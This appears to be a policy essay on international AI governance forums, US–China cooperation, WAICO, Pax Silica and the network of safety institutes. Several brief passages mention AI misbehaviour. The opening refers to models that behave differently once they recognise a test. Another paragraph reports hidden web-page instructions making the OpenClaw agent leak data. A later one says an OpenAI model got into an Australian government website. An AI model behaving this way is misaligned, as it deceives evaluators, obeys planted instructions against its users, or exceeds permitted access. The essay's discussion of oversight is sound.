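Testing methods are the best place for the US and China to start working together. At Brookings, Sheehan suggested two problems that both countries share: how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognizes a test, and how to build a sealed environment that contains it. Neither government would lose much by helping the other solve these. Some results would have to stay secret, especially those on weapons. US nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024.

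A carefully written incident warning can reveal very little. In March 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency team publicly warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, leak data, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A foreign government could have used that warning at once. But warnings come after something has gone wrong, so Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news site Caixin in November, wanted the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before a release.

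Open-weight models are the main obstacle to keeping dangerous abilities from criminals, and TC260 acknowledges their weaknesses. MacCarthy and Schonander would not press China to give up open models, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. They suggest joint research on making the models more secure, which seems the most China would accept for now. If that research fails, cooperation against criminal misuse will do little about the models criminals can get most easily.

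The United States and China could exchange little more than general guidelines on model security. Neither government wants terrorists to steal a dangerous model, but American officials consider China one of the most likely thieves, so they are very unlikely to explain their defenses to it.

Limits on development are the hardest to verify, because satellites can find a large data center but cannot show what its chips are computing. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is interested in such limits anyway. In September, both dismissed Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, and Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

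### Three ways of including China

Full membership of the network of safety institutes would give China a say in common methods from the start and give its experts less reason to dismiss the results as American. But other members might share less about the weaknesses of American models with the whole network, including Kenya and Singapore. Membership is therefore a poor first step, at least until CnAISDA or another Chinese body can show that it has test results of its own to share.

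Letting China attend selected sessions would avoid most of this. Britain used a version of this approach at Bletchley, and the network could use it for tests on open-weight models, like those in its first two joint exercises. The drawback is that China would have a lower status than the members. Cai's demand for reciprocity suggests that the members would have to let Chinese experts help design the exercises those experts attend.

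A bilateral channel suits urgent or sensitive messages, such as a warning about a runaway model, because only two governments see them. It can also bring in officials with real authority. But bilateral talks depend heavily on relations between the two governments, and they leave out countries that use American and Chinese models without building their own. Cai wants AI governance to include the Global South for this reason, and TC260 names WAICO as a main platform for cooperation.

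Inviting China to selected sessions of the network would work well alongside a bilateral channel. The United States and China could exchange incident warnings privately, while the network invited CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory to a joint exercise on two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese. Each participant would run the same tests and publish its settings and scores. If the Chinese participant's scores differed, the others could repeat the tests to find out why.

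## Whether many forums help or hinder a shared approach

A plan in which China attended some of the safety institutes' sessions and exchanged warnings with the United States elsewhere would depend on separate forums supporting one another. Political scientists have argued for years about whether separate forums can do this, mostly using trade and climate agreements as evidence.

### The theory of overlapping institutions

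The idea of a regime complex is best known from climate policy. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Keohane and Victor examined why governments had never built a single system for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They thought efforts to build one were unlikely to succeed, and that a loose set of narrower institutions might adapt more easily anyway.

But Keohane and Victor did not think a loose set was automatically better, and they wanted it to meet six standards. Its rules should fit together (coherence), change behavior (effectiveness), make clear what they require (determinacy) and last (sustainability). The institutions should answer for what they do (accountability) and base their work on sound knowledge (epistemic quality). AI forums probably do worst on determinacy. A government that endorsed "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi would struggle to say what would count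 as breaking its word.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) applied the debate to AI, using the history of other international agreements to compare one central institution with many separate ones. A central body would have more political power and require fewer resources from participating states, but it would be slow to set up, hard to change, and likely to have either fewer members or weaker rules. They thought forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either arrangement.

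They mainly concluded that the design of forums matters more than how many there are, because a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also warned that the real obstacle might be rivalry between states, which a new institution would not remove. Most of today's AI forums did not exist when they wrote, so their argument depends on how similar governing AI is to governing tariffs and greenhouse gases.

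### What many forums make easier

Small groups usually reach agreement faster. Cihon and colleagues point out that in 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. AI diplomacy has followed much the same pattern. Ten countries and the European Union proposed the network of safety institutes in May 2024, and it began work six months later, having already completed a trial exercise. The UN decided in September 2024 to create its scientific panel, which presented its preliminary report 22 months later. WAICO's founders agreed quickly for such a large group, but they committed to very little.

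When one forum fails, another may still work. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, and the United States blocked it at the G7 the next year. Its supporters moved the talks to the OECD and launched it in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with the United States among the founders. The safety institutes went on testing models after the Paris summit dropped the search for risk thresholds. If UNESCO were the only forum for AI, the American departure from it at the end of December 2026 would do far more damage.

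Governments can also try an idea in one place before others copy it. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023. The Seoul summit then turned the practice into a wider voluntary commitment, and some laws now refer to such frameworks.

Separate agreements may also attract a power that would refuse a combined one. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. On AI, China supports the scientific report and the incident channel but not the Seoul texts, and the United States rejects global governance but endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Both countries would probably have refused a single treaty covering all of these subjects.

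### What they make harder

Forum shopping favors powerful states. Cihon and colleagues describe four forms: moving an issue to another institution, abandoning an institution, creating a new one, and setting several in competition. Most successful examples have been American. When developing countries wanted to discuss intellectual property in the UN's trade and development body, richer states pushed the subject into a specialized UN agency and later into the World Trade Organization. The United States and China have each created a new AI forum, Pax Silica and WAICO respectively. A country like Togo cannot do that and can only choose among forums that others have designed.

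Weaker groups sometimes benefit from having several forums, though. In the 1990s, campaigners frustrated with slow disarmament talks backed a separate negotiation, which produced the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

Duplicate work is a less dramatic but constant problem. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) report in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that by 2025 Johannes Geith and two colleagues had coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found them only weakly specialized. In July 2026, a ministry with two AI specialists would have had to miss most of the relevant meetings. In the week of 6 July, Geneva hosted the UN dialogue, the AI for Good summit and an older UN forum on the information society. Tanner and colleagues also list a new commission of about 44 national leaders, UN agency heads and technology executives, which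 first met that Wednesday. WAICO's signing in Shanghai followed a week later, and Asia-Pacific digital ministers met the week after that.

Having many forums also makes it easier for each power to avoid the other's rules. China signed neither Seoul text and the United States did not sign the Paris one, yet each could point to other forums as proof that it cooperates. A single forum would make refusal more conspicuous but could not prevent it, since a government that dislikes a rule could still stay out.

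### Whether the forums want the same things

Duplication would matter less if all the forums were working toward the same goals. The largest body of evidence on this comes from AIxGEO, a University of Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, which analyzed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, covering a decade. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) reports that bodies as different as NATO and the African Union had similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, help for workers, data protection, and uses of AI in health and climate policy. The researchers had been led to expect institutions divided along geopolitical lines.

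For one part of the project described in *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) collected 327 documents and press releases issued from 2015 to 2024 by ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and APEC, a group of 21 Asia-Pacific economies. They used a language model to help with the first sorting by theme, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including the digital economy, gender equality, education, work and climate policy.

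The bodies differ in how they pursue these aims. On transparency, APEC emphasizes having officials approve a system before it is used. ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turobov calls such approaches functionally equivalent because in each case the people affected can examine, contest and correct the decision.

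The documents do not show that many forums can produce a shared approach in practice. The research covers what these bodies published, not what happened to people, such as those refused a loan by an algorithm. ASEAN's guide is voluntary, so a bank may never give its customers the notice that the guide recommends.

The ten themes are also very broad. One is "AI strategy and policy", which any forum on AI would probably mention. None is specifically about testing models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control, so the study is weak evidence of agreement on frontier AI.

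Turobov attributes the similarities to shared problems rather than negotiation, but the bodies are not independent. Seven ASEAN members also belong to APEC, and nine APEC members belong to the G20. The G20 took its 2019 principles from the OECD. Some of the similarity must come from the same governments repeating their positions in several bodies.

Guey and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from a much smaller sample, finding that a "second pole" of AI governance was forming around sovereignty and development. In June 2026 they scored 15 AI texts and institutions, adding points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting points for emphasis on rights and safety. The European Union's AI Act scored −2, the UN panel and dialogue 0, and both WAICO and the BRICS statement from Rio +2.

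This result comes partly from their formula. It subtracts safety from development, so a forum strongly committed to both scores no higher than one that ignores them. The researchers had not yet tested whether other people would score the texts the same way. They also had to score WAICO from China's proposal because the agreement did not yet exist, and they gave it only one point out of five for organizational structure. The agreement signed in July provides, at least on paper, for everything on their list: a charter, a secretariat, funding, voting rules and a defined membership.

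The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because most forums mention the same subjects but disagree about which come first. Guey and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that agreement on a few principles hid wide differences over what those principles meant.

### Who is left out

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Council of Europe negotiations and the Bletchley Declaration. The members of the G7 took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none.

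The count left out regional bodies, so an African country could be absent from all seven and still have helped write the African Union's AI strategy. It also treated endorsing a short declaration the same as negotiating a treaty. Even so, it showed how few governments were present when the first international texts on AI were written.

Natorski studied participation up to mid-2025, using public documents, interviews and his own attendance at meetings. He separated closed frameworks, such as those of NATO and the African Union, from open ones that outsiders may join. Some open frameworks had grown well beyond their founders. The G7's Hiroshima process, for example, had a Friends Group made up of the European Union and 54 states, including Kenya, Laos, Nigeria and Vietnam.

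The figure of 118 is now out of date. In 2026, 89 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and 163 sent delegations to the UN dialogue in Geneva. But countries can take part without helping to draft the texts. Members of the Friends Group, for example, support a code that the G7 had already written. A count of the governments that helped to draft each text would probably still look much more like the 2024 count.

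### Whether the groups are closed blocs

According to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), maps of a "new Cold War" circulated online in August 2026, showing Pax Silica's members in blue and WAICO's in red. Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups.

The table shows whether that picture holds for twelve countries. The WAICO signatories come from SESEC's August list, and the Pax Silica members come from the July list in Starr (2026), *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*. The last column shows which countries were founding members of the network of safety institutes.

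| Country | WAICO | Pax Silica | BRICS | G20 | Safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Partner | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | Through the African Union | Yes |
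| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rwanda | No | No | No | Through the African Union | No |

Kazakhstan chose to join both groups. Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two commitments do not conflict on paper, since Pax Silica is about supply chains and WAICO is mostly about access and training. Airlangga Hartarto, an Indonesian minister, made the same point when explaining why his country had joined WAICO, calling the groups "not necessarily at odds".

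Some American officials were more concerned about countries joining rival initiatives. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) relays a Reuters report of 14 August about a draft State Department letter to the countries behind the June statement on AI opportunity. The draft warned that taking part in Pax Silica could be incompatible with membership of competing initiatives. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* quotes one line from it: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." When Reuters reported on the letter, the department had not sent it and the text could still change.

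The letter would give Washington an awkward choice. IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* notes that the United States sees Kazakhstan as a potentially essential supplier of critical minerals, which Pax Silica exists to secure. Expelling Kazakhstan to make the group more loyal would also make it less able to secure those minerals.

The full membership lists give some support to the idea of blocs. Fewer countries were in both WAICO and Pax Silica than the four or so expected if countries had joined at random. But the maps exaggerate how much of the world has chosen a side. Even if every European Union member is counted as a member of Pax Silica, 112 of the UN's 193 members had joined neither group by August. Most BRICS members had signed the WAICO agreement, but India and the United Arab Emirates were in Pax Silica, and Egypt and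 Saudi Arabia were in neither.

In June, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries that were absent from Western-led bodies, set no political conditions for joining, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. The first two predictions were clearly right. The third also held, since only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia were in both, but this small overlap is weaker evidence of a divide. The partnership had only 28 member countries, so a random choice of 37 countries would have included about five of them.

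The network of safety institutes is more worrying. Seven of its ten founding members are also in Pax Silica, only Kenya is in WAICO, and none is in BRICS. The countries are therefore most divided in the forum where experts compare ways of testing models. The network's members did not plan this division, but it leaves much of the world with little reason to adopt their test methods.

### Four functions, four different answers

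A second forum can help with some tasks and hinder others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted several institutions, each working in one or more functional areas, rather than a single solution.

#### Scientific assessment

Duplication does the least harm in reports on AI risks, because a government that distrusts one report can read another. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noticed that the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report covered many of the same risks, including biosecurity and damage to the labor market. Both reports also identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before a release.

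The two reports' agreement is less independent than it looks, because Yoshua Bengio leads one project and co-chairs the other, and both summarize published research. Producing both also takes up more of the experts' time. Still, neither report requires the major powers to agree on a policy. The UN panel published its findings even though the United States had voted against the panel's membership. If American or Chinese developers refused to share unpublished results, both reports would be less informative but still useful.

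#### Model testing

A second test is valuable if it can confirm the first test's results or find something the first missed. That requires comparable methods, as the safety institutes learned in their first joint exercise.

Rival standards are a bigger danger than repeated tests. On 8 July, at a workshop during the AI for Good summit, the Chinese research academy CAICT launched an international initiative to pool test methods and resources. The network of safety institutes is doing similar work without China. Some participants in the July discussion thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. If they did, a developer might have to pass two sets of tests, and a buyer in a third country such as Kenya would not know how to compare the results.

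A major power's absence from a testing forum matters less if its companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can test the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, whether or not China cooperates. The best American models are closed, so a forum without the United States could examine few of the most capable systems. China's absence would become more serious if its developers stopped publishing their best models.

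#### Incident warning

A backup channel can help in an emergency if all the channels use the same definitions. If three agencies describe one attack differently, the recipient may waste hours working out whether it faces one attack or several.

A warning system without the United States or China would have a serious gap, because their companies build most of the models likely to cause the worst incidents. The planned US–China channel includes both countries but leaves out the UN's other 191 members. When an OpenAI model got into an Australian government website in June, the Australian government needed to know. A wider forum would have to pass on warnings like that one.

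#### Binding limits

Most limits on frontier AI would fail if a major power did not join. Suppose every country except the United States and China banned training models that improve themselves without human approval. Those two countries account for about 90% of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers, so the danger would remain. The countries that obeyed the ban would also fall further behind.

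Some treaties work without the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa treaty on landmines, but a country that clears its mines protects its people whatever the others do. Limiting its own AI developers protects a country much less if a model trained abroad can harm it.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes a more basic objection to the theory of regime complexes. It argues that the theory suits everyday commercial AI, where standards bodies, ethics boards and regulators work on the same subject from different angles, but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. It describes a separate contest over AGI between American chip controls and Chinese self-sufficiency.

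That describes the politics of binding limits well but fits the other functions less well, since the same two governments agreed in September to warn each other about incidents. A later article, *The Transnational Politics of Energy* (Keohane and Victor, 2013), recommended that small groups of relevant countries work together and choose commitments that suit their national interests. For limits on frontier models, the smallest useful group would be the United States and China.

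The Council of Europe's convention is binding, but it does not limit how capable a model may be. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. Canada, Japan, Israel and Georgia had signed it but not ratified it.

### Ways of linking the forums

Shortly before the Paris summit ended, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that AI governance should not be consolidated in one place, because only a distributed network could keep up with the technology. The parts of such a network would still need to be connected, and the available proposals for connecting them differ a good deal in how much trust they require.

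#### Shared reports

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report could share a list of the studies they rely on and note where their judgments differ. Experts would not have to search the same literature twice, and readers could see when two findings came from a single experiment. Merging the two completely would save more work, but it would leave governments without an alternative if political pressure damaged the combined report. The American government might also reject findings it would have accepted from a project outside the UN.

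#### Common incident formats

A standard incident form looks like the best first step because forums could use it without recognizing one another. California and New York have already coordinated on how to define an AI incident, and the OECD has an incident taxonomy that some participants in the Hiroshima process want more countries to adopt. The G20 could approve a short version, which the United States and China could then use in their channel and WAICO could offer to its members.

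The form would need two parts, because participants in the July discussion wanted to separate what developers tell the public from what they tell only institutions and evaluators. The public part might give the date, the type of system and the harm. The restricted part could contain technical details that defenders need but attackers would also want.

A common form would let governments add up the incident reports they receive and notice when a country with many developers has sent none, though it would not make anyone report.

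#### Mutual recognition of tests

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test result instead of repeating the test. Regulators already do this for chemicals. Since 1981, an OECD system has let them accept safety data from laboratories in other participating countries if the laboratories follow agreed methods and submit to inspections. Some countries outside the OECD, including India, take part.

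Turobov and colleagues would go further and accept rules that differ in form if they provide equivalent protection. This could work for a notice that tells people they are talking to a chatbot. It is premature for rules on dangerous capabilities, because independent testers do not yet have settled standards. A developer can also update a model the day after it is tested, unlike a chemical, which stays the same after it leaves the laboratory.

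Governments could start by recognizing each other's results from one narrow test on one fixed version of a model, without having to recognize each other's decisions. India could accept a British finding about how much a model helps with cyberattacks and still decide for itself whether to allow the model in its power stations.

#### A division of labor

One participant in the July discussion said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra, instead of creating new rules. But a regime complex has no coordinator that everyone accepts. The United States, for example, would be very unlikely to let the UN assign work to its safety institute.

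Governments could still divide the work informally. The safety institutes have the most experience with test methods, and the UN can reach the most ministries. WAICO could concentrate on training and leave measuring frontier risks to bodies with access to more frontier models. China might agree if its experts helped develop the measurements, but would be unlikely to accept methods from a network that excludes it.

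Cihon and colleagues proposed a more modest kind of coordination, in which someone would regularly check whether the forums' rules conflict, whether the forums are working together, and whether anyone is filling the gaps. They suggested giving the results to the OECD's AI policy observatory or to the board that coordinates the UN's agencies. The observatory would be more acceptable to Washington and the board to Beijing, so the two bodies might have to review the results jointly.

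Such a review would find few direct contradictions so far, mainly because most of the texts require little. It would be more useful for spotting gaps, such as the lack of a general arrangement for warning countries outside the US–China channel.
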